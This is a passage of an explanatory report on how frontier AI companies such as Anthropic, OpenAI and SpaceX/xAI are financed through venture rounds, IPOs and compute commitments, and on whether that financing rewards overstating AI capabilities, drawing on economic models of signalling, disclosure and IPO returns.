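# AI Companies' Financing and the Incentive to Overstate What AI Can Do

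## How AI companies are financed, and what critics say it does to their claims

The companies that train the most capable general AI models, known as frontier developers, need many large data centres full of specialised chips, and the electricity to run them. They have to order this computing power, or compute, years before they know how much it will earn. Investors have put hundreds of billions of dollars into two of these companies, Anthropic (which makes the Claude models) and OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT). In 2026 money began to come from the stock market as well. SpaceX, the rocket company that owns the AI developer xAI, listed its shares in June, and Anthropic followed in November.

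Critics say this way of financing AI rewards companies for exaggerating what their systems can do and for hiding any slowdown in progress. This criticism combines several claims that need different evidence. Most of them depend on who provides the money and what each party gets in return.

### Where the money comes from

A young company usually starts by selling shares privately in a venture round, where it and a few investors agree on a price for the whole firm. OpenAI raised $110 billion this way in February 2026, at a valuation of $730 billion before the new money, according to its *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026). Amazon invested $50 billion, and the chipmaker NVIDIA and the Japanese investment group SoftBank invested $30 billion each. Anthropic raised $65 billion in May, and Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* puts its valuation at $965 billion,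 including the new money. These investors receive no interest, and nobody has to repay them. They profit if someone later buys their shares at a higher price. If the company fails, they are paid last and usually get nothing.

A convertible note begins as a loan and turns into shares on agreed terms, so its holder has a lender's protection early on and a shareholder's gain if the firm grows. Amazon put $8.0 billion into Anthropic through such notes between 2023 and 2025, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Anthropic reported a loss of about $80 billion for the first half of 2026, even though its cash flow for the period was positive, at $3.9 billion. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) traced the loss to the rise in the company's own value, which made the shares due to noteholders worth more and so increased the obligation Anthropic had to record.

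An initial public offering, or IPO, is a company's first sale of shares to the general public. In the United States, the company must first file a prospectus, called Form S-1, and is legally liable for errors in it. Banks known as underwriters sell the shares for a fee. The company receives the money from new shares, and earlier investors receive the money from any existing shares they sell in the offering.

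Bonds and ordinary loans pay fixed interest and then return the principal, and the borrower must pay both before shareholders get anything. The lender earns no more if the company becomes ten times as valuable. A lender therefore cares mainly about whether the borrower will survive, while a shareholder cares mainly about how large it might become. Some borrowing happens outside the AI company. A separate company is set up to borrow money, build a data centre or buy chips, and rent them to the AI company. Its lenders depend on that rent, and if the AI company stops paying, they are left with a building and some chips that lose value quickly.

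The largest sums are compute commitments, which appear under none of these headings. These are contracts to buy or lease computing power for years ahead. They oblige a company to pay, as debt does, though it may not have to record them as debt. Mowshowitz put Anthropic's commitments at roughly $800 billion in late October 2026. By the amended prospectus of 10 November they had reached $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of that, $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. Some of the contracts may require Anthropic to pay even for capacity it doesn't use. The investor site Inter Capital describes a looser contract with SpaceX, which costs $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 but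 which either side can end with 90 days' notice.

At a conference in December 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company risks losing customers to competitors if it orders too little compute, and not having enough revenue to cover its bills if it orders too much. He said Anthropic plans around a scenario near the 10th percentile, with growth low enough that the company expects to exceed it about nine times in ten.

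Companies that sell computing power to AI companies often own shares in them. Inter Capital reports that in April 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $25 billion more in Anthropic, and Anthropic agreed to spend over $100 billion on Amazon's cloud services over ten years. According to Anthropic (2026), seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, bought a further $26.0 billion of its shares in a private sale alongside its IPO. Such a supplier gains on both its sales and its shares if AI does well, and can lose on both if it does badly.

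If revenue falls short, shareholders lose money first, then lenders. Losses can then spread to the firms that built data centres for a customer that can no longer pay, some of which borrowed to build them. Matt Scherer's *The Anthropic IPO is a matter of Wall Street vs Main Street* (2026) gives the software and cloud company Oracle as an example. Oracle has borrowed an extraordinary amount to build data centres, especially for OpenAI, without the dependable profits of Amazon, Google, Meta or Microsoft.

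### Two record share offerings

SpaceX raised $75 billion in June 2026, more than all US IPOs of the previous two years combined, according to EMARKETER's *IPOs test investor appetite for unprofitable AI giants* (2026). The underwriters then used an option to sell extra shares, which took the total to $85.7 billion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). On 18 November the market valued SpaceX at about $1.9 trillion.

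That same day, Anthropic priced its shares above its suggested range of $70 to $78, at $83, a price that valued the company at about $1.5 trillion (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83*, Associated Press). The first batch of shares raised $81 billion. The underwriters' option brought the total to $93.5 billion, of which Anthropic received $91.6 billion.

Anthropic's shares opened 34% above the offer price on 19 November and closed the day at $97.17. They fell as low as $73.85 during the following week, then closed at $106.45 on 30 November, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). On 7 December they closed at $115.68, according to Moadel's *Anthropic Has Jumped 20% Since Its First Close in November* (2026). That is 39% above the offer price and 57% above the low of about two weeks earlier.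 Claude is very unlikely to have improved that much in two weeks, which is a reason for caution about judging the technology by share prices.

Published valuations of the company differ even more than the share prices do. Moadel's figure of about $905 billion, at roughly $117 a share, implies fewer than 8 billion shares, while $1.5 trillion at $83 a share implies about 18 billion. The $1.5 trillion valuation is "fully diluted", meaning it includes shares the company has promised but not yet issued.

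OpenAI does not plan to list before 2027 and still relies on private investors. As of 2 December, it had not yet completed a $20 billion round at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Pritchard (2026), in *OpenAI Struggles to Close Its $20 Billion Round*, which cites the *Financial Times*. Even Alphabet, Google's parent, has turned to investors. By early June it had announced a plan to raise $80 billion for AI infrastructure, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*. SpaceX had $50.7 billion of debt in 2025, and analysts expect it to have $350 billion in 2029, according to Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*. SpaceX also leases compute to Anthropic and Google, and its AI segment brought in $7.56 billion of its $14.6 billion revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

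The main firms as of early December 2026, in US dollars (a dash is a blank, not a zero):

| Firm | Listed? | Main funding | Cash | Debt | Commitments or spending | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, since November 2026 | Venture rounds, convertible notes, IPO | About $131bn before the IPO, which with the private sale added about $118bn before fees | $6.2bn | $900.9bn committed, to 2045 | Mowshowitz; Anthropic; Ortutay; EconoTimes |
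| OpenAI | No | Venture rounds | — | — | — | OpenAI; Pritchard |
| SpaceX with xAI | Yes, since June 2026 | IPO, debt, sales of satellite internet, launches and compute | — | $50.7bn (2025) | About $70bn of capital spending expected in 2026 | Gerut |
| Alphabet | Yes | Existing businesses, plus a planned $80bn raise | — | — | — | Axios; Scherer |
| Meta | Yes | Existing businesses | — | — | — | Scherer |
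| Oracle | Yes | Existing businesses and heavy borrowing | — | Heavy; credit-risk measures at a record in October | — | Scherer |
| CoreWeave (rents out AI chips) | Yes | Heavy borrowing, much of it at high interest | — | Heavy; in October, market measures implied a 60% chance of default within five years | — | Scherer |

CoreWeave and Oracle can thus fairly be called heavily indebted, but Anthropic had about 21 times as much cash as debt before its IPO. That cash, $131 billion, would also have covered its compute bills for the following twelve months, but it was only about 15% of its total commitments. Adding the proceeds of the share sales raises the proportion to about 28%. Anthropic can meet all of these commitments only if its revenue grows a great deal or investors keep providing money.

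Scherer calls these commitments a form of off-balance-sheet debt and puts them at more than 25 times Anthropic's annual revenue. The multiple depends heavily on the period chosen, and is about 13 if the third quarter's revenue of $17.0 billion is annualized. Unlike a borrower, who has already spent the lender's money, Anthropic will receive computing power in return for most of what it pays. That is less reassuring if customers turn out not to want the capacity.

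### What the critics argue

Michael Hartnett, chief strategist at Bank of America, sees the listings more as an exit for early investors, who can pass on risks they have carried for years, than as an opportunity for the public. Zhao (赵) reports in *AI巨头们急于IPO，本质上是一场让普通人接盘的资本“逃生游戏”？*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, that the columnist Alberto Romero takes up this view. Romero argues that founders and early shareholders will grow rich if AI succeeds, and that if it fails they will already have sold, leaving pension funds, index funds and small investors with the loss. Romero thinks the companies are hurrying to go public because the story that human-level AI is about to arrive is becoming less persuasive. Scherer, who co-wrote a report on the dangers of an AI crash, argues that investors were right to lose confidence in the autumn of 2026, and that a successful Anthropic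 IPO would only move risk from Silicon Valley and Wall Street to ordinary people.

These arguments are mainly about who bears the risk, and they could be correct even if every statement by an AI company were true. The argument that financing encourages exaggeration starts with how AI companies are valued. Their price depends mostly on profits in the distant future. *Wall Street still can’t price AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Nizar Tarhuni of the data firm PitchBook said on a panel that investors may have to accept that 80% of a company's present value lies in what it earns more than a decade from now. Accounts can't show what those earnings will be, so what executives say about the future of AI can move the price directly. A company with bills stretching to 2045 will probably need investors more than once. Admitting that progress had slowed would hurt it most when it needed the next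 round, and would also lower the value of the shares its employees and founders hold.

Romero thinks that founders who predict superintelligence by 2027 are probably sincere, and that the transfer of risk happens regardless of their motives. Overstatement can also be sincere, since the term here means any claim stronger than the evidence the speaker had when making it. Investors who look for boldness will tend to fund people who sincerely believe bold things.

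Hartnett's exit argument fits the Anthropic IPO rather badly. Existing shareholders sold about 24 million of the 1,127 million shares, or 2%, and the company received the money from the rest. Insiders can sell more as their lockups, the agreements that bar them from selling, expire. Some shares became available for sale in the first days of trading, and Moadel mentions another 165 million still to come. At SpaceX, Elon Musk cannot sell his shares until 2027. The better test of the exit argument is therefore what insiders do after the lockups end.

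### The case that listing disciplines firms

Jill Chase, a partner at Alphabet's investment fund CapitalG, takes the opposite view. Chase called Anthropic's listing a favour to public and private markets, because public investors had been guessing about much of the AI industry and could now study it. Chase has an interest here, since Google holds Anthropic shares, but outsiders did learn a lot from the listing. In September 2026, AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) found just over $180 billion of compute commitments in the company's announcements, and no audited accounts. Two months later, the amended prospectus disclosed two figures that a private company could have kept to itself. It put compute commitments at five times AllMind's total, and it showed an operating loss of $567 million for the third quarter, after a profit in the second, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings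 to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

Selling shares may also ease the pressure to impress, since shares have no repayment date and a company with plenty of cash can withstand a disappointing year. But investors judge a listed company every day. Albergotti (2026) recalls in *The real reason not to IPO* that OpenAI and Anthropic were once essentially research laboratories, free of Wall Street analysts.

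Public shareholders cannot do much by voting. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a structure in which a company owned by the founders holds 50.1% of the votes on general matters and a separate trust elects most of the board. Any discipline has to come through disclosure, legal liability and the share price. If that discipline works, one would expect OpenAI, which is still private, to overstate more freely than Anthropic does now, and each company to become more careful around the time it files to go public.

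### Four claims inside the argument

The critics' case has separate parts, and a reader may accept one and reject the next. The most modest is that AI companies have an incentive to overstate what AI can do. Theory can show when a seller of shares or a borrower gains from exaggeration, and contracts and pay packages show what particular people are paid for. The claim would be doubtful if investors discounted what companies say so heavily that it changed neither prices nor financing terms.

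Showing that a company overstated what its AI can do requires evidence of what the company knew when it made the claim. An independent evaluation, a test that someone other than the developer designs and runs, can show that a claim was wrong, but not that the company had reason to know so at the time. That takes internal documents, which reach the public mostly through court cases. Suspicions often have an ordinary explanation. When Anthropic's first public filing, on 26 October, left out the third quarter, some people accused the company of hiding bad results. Mowshowitz thought 26 days after the end of the quarter was too soon to have the accounts ready, and the company published them a week later.

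Even if firms overstate what AI can do, financing may not be the cause. Executives may exaggerate because they believe in their product, or to win customers and recruits. One can separate these explanations by comparing the same firm before and after it raises money, or by comparing firms that need outside money to different degrees. If Alphabet and Meta, which make large profits from other businesses, talk about AI in the same way as OpenAI, the need for cash explains less than critics suppose. This comparison is imperfect because Alphabet also has shareholders to please and is raising money.

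A technical plateau, meaning a lasting slowdown in how much new models improve, would appear in tests on which models can still raise their scores. Romero's evidence, as Zhao relates it, is that Microsoft cancelled licences for Anthropic's coding tool because of the cost, and Starbucks gave up an AI tool after nine months because it was unreliable. Such cases count against claims that AI already pays for itself, but they don't show whether next year's model will be better or cheaper. Companies can also overstate what AI can do while progress is fast, if they promise that it will be faster still.

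### Kinds of claim

Statements by AI companies differ in what would prove them wrong, and in how soon.

A capability claim concerns what a system can do now. When OpenAI announced its $110 billion funding round, it wrote that its programming tool Codex gives anyone who wants to make software "the power of a top engineer". Outsiders could test that claim the same day, though they might disagree about what a top engineer does. Its appearance in a funding announcement shows that companies make capability claims while raising money, but is not evidence that this claim was too strong.

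A trajectory claim is about how fast AI will improve, or what it will be able to do by some date. In its amended prospectus, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI in its own safety policy. Nobody outside the company could check this at the time, and the word "may" allows for the possibility that it won't happen. The statement is also hard to call a boast, because Anthropic listed it among the risks.

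Usage claims count customers or activity. In the same February announcement, OpenAI reported that 1.6 million people used Codex each week, more than triple the number at the start of the year. OpenAI holds the records that would confirm this figure, and even an accurate count of users would not measure how well Codex works.

Revenue claims look the most solid, but they depend on how a company counts sales. In late May 2026, Anthropic's run rate, which is revenue from a recent short period scaled up to a year, was $47 billion. The company later reported $11.6 billion for April to June, or about $46 billion a year, which supports the earlier figure under Anthropic's own accounting method. Futurum Group questioned that method. Anthropic reports some sales gross, including the partner's share of the customer's payment, so a competitor that reports only what it keeps would show less revenue for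 the same business.

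## What economic theory predicts about firms that sell shares or borrow

A company that issues shares can gain from exaggeration even if its owners never sell any of their own. Suppose a firm is truly worth $90 billion and wants to raise $10 billion for computing power. With the new money it will be worth $100 billion, so if it doesn't exaggerate, the new investors get 10%. The old owners keep 90%, which is worth the $90 billion they started with.

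Suppose instead that the firm exaggerates what its models can do, and investors accept a value of $108 billion, which is 20% too high. They expect the firm to be worth $118 billion once they have paid, so their $10 billion buys only 8.5% of it. The old owners keep 91.5% of a firm that is really worth $100 billion, a gain of about $1.5 billion. The new investors lose the same amount, because they paid $10 billion for shares worth about $8.5 billion.

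The gain equals the overpricing ($18 billion) times the fraction of the firm sold (8.5%). Raising only $1 billion at the same inflated value would bring the earlier shareholders less than $0.2 billion. Anthropic sold about 6% of itself in its IPO. If investors had overvalued it by 20%, a purely hypothetical figure, the earlier shareholders would have gained roughly $14 billion. That is only about 1% of what they owned, and a scandal could easily cost them more.

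### How much exaggeration pays

A small model shows how owners might weigh that gain against that risk. It needs four quantities:

- m is the inflation: the amount, in billions of dollars, by which the firm's statements overstate its value.
- λ (lambda) is how far the share price moves for each dollar of inflation. If investors treat the firm's statements as weak evidence, λ is close to 0, and if they take them at face value, it is 1.
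- s is the fraction of the firm that the owners sell at that price, through new shares or their own.
- c measures how steeply the expected penalties rise. Penalties include lawsuits, lost customers and distrust at the next funding round, each weighted by how likely it is.

Inflation raises the price by λm, and the owners gain on the fraction they sell, so their gain is sλm. The expected penalty is cm²/2. Because of the square, an exaggeration twice as large costs four times as much, which is plausible if big exaggerations are both easier to detect and more damaging. An extra dollar of inflation therefore brings in sλ and costs cm. The owners do best to stop where the two are equal, which gives the chosen inflation:

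m* = sλ/c

| Case | s | λ | c | Chosen inflation | Gain on shares sold | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10% | 0.5 | 0.005 | $10bn | $0.50bn | $0.25bn |
| Owners sell twice as much | 20% | 0.5 | 0.005 | $20bn | $2.00bn | $1.00bn |
| Penalties twice as steep | 10% | 0.5 | 0.010 | $5bn | $0.25bn | $0.125bn |
| Both changes | 20% | 0.5 | 0.010 | $10bn | $1.00bn | $0.50bn |
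| Owners sell nothing | 0% | 0.5 | 0.005 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The row with both changes resembles an IPO. The firm sells more shares than usual, which raises s, but it also takes on legal liability for its prospectus, which raises c. These effects can cancel out, so the model doesn't imply that firms exaggerate most when they go public.

The model tends to predict some exaggeration because it assumes that the first dollar of exaggeration adds almost no expected penalty. If being caught in even a small lie would ruin a founder's reputation, the model should also include a fixed penalty. In the starting case, exaggerating leaves the owners $0.25 billion better off, so a fixed expected penalty above that amount would keep them honest.

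### Why firms inflate even when investors expect it

The argument so far assumes that investors are rather naive. If they know that a firm in this position will inflate by $10 billion, they can allow for it, and the owners gain nothing. Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, showed that managers who care about the share price may still inflate, even though some economists had concluded that they wouldn't bother.

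In the starting case, investors expect $10 billion of inflation. A firm that inflates by that much gets the correct price, so its owners gain nothing and still face $0.25 billion in expected penalties. A firm that tells the truth does worse. Investors mistake its modest statements for the padded statements of a weaker firm and, with λ at 0.5, mark the price down by $5 billion. Owners who are selling a tenth of the firm lose $0.5 billion, so inflating costs them less. Firms and investors would both be content with honest statements that investors believed, but if investors believed them, each firm would have a reason to inflate. Stein compares the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, and economists call this behaviour signal jamming.

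Stein's own model is about profits. Managers can raise this year's profit by giving up a larger amount next year, for instance by spending less on looking after customers. Investors see the profit but not the sacrifice. If a manager will sell a fraction π of their shares at today's price, the amount of next year's profit they will give up for one more dollar now is:

(1 + r)/(1 − π) × (1 + πα/r)

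Here r is the annual discount rate and α is the weight that investors put on this year's profit when they forecast later profits. If r is 10%, a manager who plans to sell no shares will give up at most $1.10 next year to add a dollar to this year's profit. That is the dollar plus its normal return. If the manager plans to sell a tenth of their shares and α is 0.5, the maximum rises to about $1.83. Investors foresee this and pay a fair price, so the firm bears the loss.

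This matters for the critics' argument because exaggeration can be widespread without causing heavy losses for new investors. New investors lose only if they underestimate how much firms exaggerate. That is more plausible in AI than in older industries, because few of the boldest promises have reached their deadlines and investors have little to judge new claims against, but critics would still need separate evidence that it is happening.

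Stein's formula also helps identify what a firm will exaggerate. If a start-up's income depends on products it hasn't developed yet, its current profit is a poor guide to its future, so α is small and managers have less reason to inflate that profit. Stein reports a joke among analysts of high-tech start-ups that they don't worry about current earnings until the earnings turn positive. The pressure to exaggerate should fall instead on the measures investors do use to forecast. Aghion and Stein (2008) apply similar reasoning to firms that choose between fast growth and high profit margins depending on which the stock market rewards. If investors in AI look at test scores, user numbers and run rates, AI companies have reason to exaggerate those figures.

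This applies even when a firm isn't currently selling shares. In Stein's model, managers who expect to need new shareholders later care about today's share price. Cash reserves and steady income protect them from that pressure. Google's AI researchers should therefore feel less of it than OpenAI's managers.

Share prices alone can't show whether managers behave this way. Prices usually rise when firms announce new investments, and some economists took this as a sign that managers have no reason to sacrifice the long term. Stein replied that managers under pressure approve only exceptionally profitable projects, so each announcement is good news even though they have turned down other worthwhile projects. A rise in an AI company's share price after a product launch is similarly hard to interpret. Investors may have believed the company's claims, or they may have discounted them heavily and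 still been pleasantly surprised.

### When investors can learn from what a company says

How much investors can learn from a firm that wants to impress them depends largely on whether they can check what it says. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied the case in which they can't. In their model of what economists call cheap talk, the speaker knows more than the listener, faces no direct penalty for lying, and has somewhat different interests. The listener learns only coarse information, but learns more when the two sides' interests are closer.

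For example, suppose a developer knows how far its research has come on a scale from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely beforehand. It wants investors to believe a figure 10 points above the truth. An exact report is not credible, because investors would expect the extra 10 points. But investors can still believe a vaguer report that progress is "below 30", which they take to mean about 15, or "above 30", which they take to mean about 65. A developer at 25 wants investors to believe 35, which is closer to 15 than to 65, so it truthfully reports being below 30. If it wanted investors to believe a figure 25 or more points too high, even vague reports would carry no information.

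An owner who is selling out completely wants the highest possible price and shares no interest with the buyer, so the owner's "cheap talk", the economic term for claims that cost nothing to make and can't be checked, should be worthless to the buyer. Founders who must raise money again, or who will hold their shares for years, have more reason to avoid disappointing investors. Even so, their claims about what AI will do in 2030 come close to cheap talk.

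The opposite case is a seller who can hide facts but can't falsify them. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, showed that such a seller ends up revealing everything that matters, and credited Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument. Suppose five developers have test results of 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10, which they can publish or withhold. If all stay silent, investors assume each has the average result, 50, so the developers with 90 and 70 publish. The average of the remaining three is 30, so the developer with 50 publishes too. That lowers the average to 20, so the developer with 30 publishes. Only the developer with 10 stays silent, and investors can infer from its silence that it has the worst result.

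This outcome depends on demanding conditions. Publishing must be free, and investors must know that the test results exist and be able to confirm them. Milgrom notes that the buyer in this model can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." If investors can't tell whether a developer ran a test and disliked the result or never ran it, they can infer much less from the developer's silence, and bad results can stay hidden.

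Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a limited number of facts. The seller then reports the most favourable ones, and a sensible buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. A developer that runs forty tests and announces the best eight is in the seller's position. Every number may be accurate, but the announcement is still an overstatement if it leads readers to think that the other thirty-two results are similar.

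Most real statements fall between these extremes, since firms can exaggerate but face some penalty for it. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, analysed this middle ground. Almost every speaker claims to be better than they are, and listeners adjust for the exaggeration. As in Stein's model, anyone who told the plain truth would be undervalued. But claims have an upper limit, so the best speakers bunch together at the highest claims, while weaker ones remain distinguishable. More speakers bunch there when the penalty for lying is small, and statements approach the truth as it grows. If this is right, investors learn very little from a firm's claim to have the best model in the world, though they can learn quite a lot from a more modest claim.

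### Overpriced shares

Investors may learn something about a firm from its decision to sell shares. In 1984 Stewart Myers and Nicholas Majluf analysed firms that know their own value better than investors do. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of firm, worth $150 billion and $50 billion, and investors can't tell them apart. Each could spend $10 billion on a project worth $12 billion. If both sell shares to pay for it, investors expect an average value of $112 billion afterwards and ask for 8.9% of either firm in return for the $10 billion. The owners of the better firm would be left with shares worth $147.5 billion, less than the $150 billion they have now, so they would rather give up the project than sell shares. Only the weaker firm sells, so investors learn to treat a share sale as bad news.

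The same idea underlies Hartnett's view that the 2026 listings were an exit for early investors. It applies less strongly to firms that have no other way to pay their bills, because good firms must then sell shares as well as bad ones. A developer that needs tens of billions of dollars for computing power each year may be in that position. Chernenko, Foley and Greenwood (2010) argue in *Agency Costs, Mispricing, and Ownership Structure* that overvaluation can lead controlling owners to list a firm they would otherwise keep private, because it compensates them for the lower price that outside shareholders would normally pay because of conflicts of interest.

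In these models, firms exaggerate or sell shares to gain from a high price. Michael Jensen, in *Agency Costs of Overvalued Equity* (2004), was more worried about what happens once the price is already too high, whoever is responsible. He defines a share as overvalued when the firm could justify its price only by pure luck. Its managers can admit this and let the price fall, which hurts shareholders and staff and means the managers may lose their jobs. Or they can try to look as if they are meeting expectations. They may use the overvalued shares to buy other firms, then spend cheap capital on risky projects, and eventually turn to manipulation or fraud.

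Jensen's main example is the energy trader Enron. He guesses that it was worth about $30 billion when the market valued it at $70 billion, and that its managers destroyed the $30 billion by trying to defend the $40 billion of overvaluation. The online toy shop eToys is closer to the situation of AI firms. It built capacity for $500 million of sales, but sales peaked at $200 million and it filed for bankruptcy 21 months after its first day of trading.

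Jensen picked these cases because they went badly, so they can't show how often overvaluation leads to deception. His Enron values are also, as he says, a guess. One part of the argument has firmer support from Kadyrzhanova and Rhodes-Kropf (2014), who found in *Governing Misvalued Firms* that, across many firms, the quality of governance affected performance when shares became overvalued. That matters for AI companies whose founders control much of the vote.

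Jensen also thought that paying managers in shares makes the problem worse, since it gives them more to lose if the share price falls. If he is right, AI companies could face this pressure without having misled anyone. General enthusiasm for AI could raise their share prices higher than any results they can deliver would justify, and their staff, who own many of the shares, would then have a reason to keep the enthusiasm going.

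### What changes when the money is borrowed

In this example, a firm owes $10 billion, and a good and a bad outcome are equally likely. If we ignore interest, $10 billion is also the most its lenders can receive. The table shows, in billions of dollars, what the firm would be worth in each outcome and how much lenders and shareholders would receive on average.

| What the firm does or says | Good outcome | Bad outcome | Average value | Lenders' average | Shareholders' average |
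|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady plan | 12 | 12 | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| Gamble | 20 | 0 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Gamble, with success described as worth 40 | 40 | 0 | 20 | 5 | 15 |
| Gamble, with a contract that pays 6 even in the bad outcome | 20 | 6 | 13 | 8 | 5 |

If a firm doubles the value it promises from success, shareholders think their stake is worth three times as much, but lenders expect the same repayment. A customer contract that pays $6 billion in the bad outcome is worth $3 billion to lenders and nothing to shareholders. A firm that borrows therefore gains little by saying that its AI will transform the world, and gains more by showing a signed contract.

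But debt can also make the owners want to gamble. In the table, the gamble is worth $10 billion on average and the steady plan $12 billion, yet shareholders prefer the gamble because it raises their share from $2 billion to $5 billion. They take the gain if it succeeds, and lenders take most of the loss if it fails. Jensen and Meckling (1976) compared this to playing poker with borrowed money when your own possible loss is small. They also noted that owners can deceive lenders by promising the safe project, borrowing on those terms, and then switching to the risky one. Lenders who expect this will lend less for the same promised repayment. Here they would lend $5 billion instead of $10 billion, so the owners bear the cost.

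A borrower therefore benefits from a different lie than a seller of shares does. Borrowers want to look safer than they are, so they might overstate how certain demand is or how long their chips will stay useful. Lenders also care about the chance of success. If the firm persuades them that the gamble will succeed 70% of the time, they value their claim at $7 billion instead of $5 billion.

That belief can determine whether lenders renew a loan. Suppose the firm has taken the gamble, the loan falls due before anyone knows how it will turn out, and the lenders could seize the chips and buildings and sell them for $6 billion. If the lenders know that the chance of success is 50%, renewing is worth only $5 billion to them, so they seize the assets and the shareholders get nothing. If they wrongly believe the chance is 70%, they renew, giving up $6 billion for a claim worth $5 billion, and the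 shareholders' claim is worth $5 billion on average. In this example the gamble is worth more than the assets would fetch, so the two sides could also have struck an honest deal, for instance by giving the lenders some shares. Firms have the most to gain from exaggeration when their lenders are close to the point of switching between seizing the assets and renewing, and nothing to gain when their lenders would renew anyway.

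Share prices and credit may also reinforce each other. Wen and Guo (2026), in *Talk, Walk, and Market Response*, draw on earlier work on asset bubbles to argue that a popular technology story can serve as implicit collateral, making it easier for a firm to borrow. They therefore expect firms that struggle to raise money to have a wider gap between how much they talk about AI and how much they actually invest in it. If so, borrowers would also have a reason to make spectacular claims, provided the claims raise the firm's market value and lenders pay attention to that value.

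Compute commitments can create some of the same incentives as debt, since suppliers bear part of the loss if an AI company cannot pay, while its shareholders keep most of the gain if demand booms. But suppliers that have invested in the company, as Amazon has in Anthropic, share that gain, so they have less reason than an ordinary lender to object to a gamble or question an ambitious claim.

### Influencing the tests

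If investors could simply check what an AI system can do, Milgrom's argument would apply and exaggeration would matter much less. Instead, they rely heavily on benchmarks, standard sets of questions or tasks used to compare models. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) notes that funders allocate money partly according to benchmark scores, which gives developers more reason to optimise for the tests.

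Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, model a developer that can spend its effort in three ways. It can make its AI better, prepare the AI for a particular test, or influence what the test contains. The weight of a question in the final score is:

w = w₀ + φℓa

Here w₀ is the weight the question would have without the developer's influence, ℓ is the developer's effort to influence the test, φ is how easily the test's design can be influenced, and a shows whether the question favours that developer. The developer receives a reward that depends on its score and pays for all three kinds of effort. Esposito and Zhang conclude that the developer will put more effort into influence when each extra point is worth more and when the design is easier to influence.

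Suppose a test gives equal weight to coding and mathematics, and a model scores 90 in coding and 60 in mathematics, for an overall score of 75. If its developer gets the weight of coding raised to 70%, the score rises to 81, though the model hasn't improved. The developer may not have to say anything false, since anyone who repeats the test will also get 81. Open changes to the weights are probably less common than less visible choices about which skills to include and when to retire a question.

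The conclusion follows almost directly from the assumptions, and Esposito and Zhang don't measure how much influence developers have. Their data mainly cover the pay of experts who do demanding evaluation work. Their account of how tests wear out may matter more in practice. As models improve, they answer most questions correctly, and only a few hard ones still separate good models from better ones, so the score becomes weaker evidence of ability. In the simple model above, a worn-out test makes an inflated claim harder to expose, which lowers c.

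### Predictions that evidence could contradict

If financing causes exaggeration, the same company should exaggerate more when it or its insiders are about to sell shares, and less afterwards. Since liability also rises when a company lists, the increase should appear mainly in interviews, blog posts and private presentations, where penalties are lower than in a prospectus. The end of a lockup, when insiders are first allowed to sell, is especially useful to study because it separates their sales from the IPO itself. If companies talk the same way throughout, financing explains little of their exaggeration. Earlier share offerings provide many more cases for this test than the AI industry does.

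The theory also predicts that companies with little cash and large bills will exaggerate more than those with large profits from other businesses, and that the difference will be greatest where a refinancing is in doubt. Within one company, promises about the distant future will be more inflated than claims outsiders can test immediately. Companies will emphasize contracts and the certainty of demand when presenting to lenders, and how large the profits could be when presenting to shareholders. A company that tells both groups the same story about superintelligence would be hard to reconcile with the theory, unless its executives believe the story or its lenders are relying on its share price.

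If investors are as sceptical as Stein assumes, shares sold after bold claims should do no worse than others in the long run. If they do worse, investors were probably too trusting, which would support the critics' fear for ordinary shareholders. Some of these differences could arise without deliberate deception, because companies that need outside money may be younger and run by more optimistic people. Comparing a company with itself over time removes part of that problem.

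The theory also predicts that companies will sometimes understate. A company buying back its own shares wants a low price, as do employees about to receive options whose exercise price depends on the current share price. In the simple model, a buyback makes s negative. If the company buys back 5% of its shares and everything else stays as in the starting case, it chooses inflation of minus $5 billion. A borrower asking its lenders for easier terms may also want to look weaker than it is. Jensen advised managers to talk an excessive share price down before they become trapped by it. Managers who expect punishment for missing a forecast also have a reason to set a low one. AI companies may have further reasons to understate what their systems can do, such as avoiding regulation or keeping a discovery from competitors.

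A theory that allows for both overstatement and understatement could explain almost anything after the fact. Before looking at what a company and its insiders said, one therefore has to establish whether they were buying or selling, how much cash they had, and what they risked by being wrong.

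## What earlier share offerings and technology booms show

If companies sell shares when investors overvalue them, the buyers should earn poor returns later. Ritter tested this in *The Long-run Performance of Initial Public Offerings* (1991), comparing each of 1,526 US companies that went public between 1975 and 1984 with an established company of similar size in the same industry. Shares in the new companies, bought at the close of the first trading day and held for three years, returned on average 27 percentage points less than shares in the established ones. Companies that listed in the busiest years for offerings did worst. Ritter concluded that investors are periodically too optimistic about young growth companies, and that firms use these periods to sell shares.

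Ritter has since extended the count in *Initial Public Offerings* (2025), which covers 9,181 US companies that listed between 1980 and 2023. In the table, returns run from the first day's close for up to three years. "Similar firms" are established companies with about the same market value and the same ratio of accounting value to market value.

| Companies | Number | Average return | Gap to the market (points) | Gap to similar firms (points) |
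|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 9,181 | 19.4% | −20.2 | −8.8 |
| Sales of at least $1bn | 835 | 32.2% | −1.8 | +0.1 |
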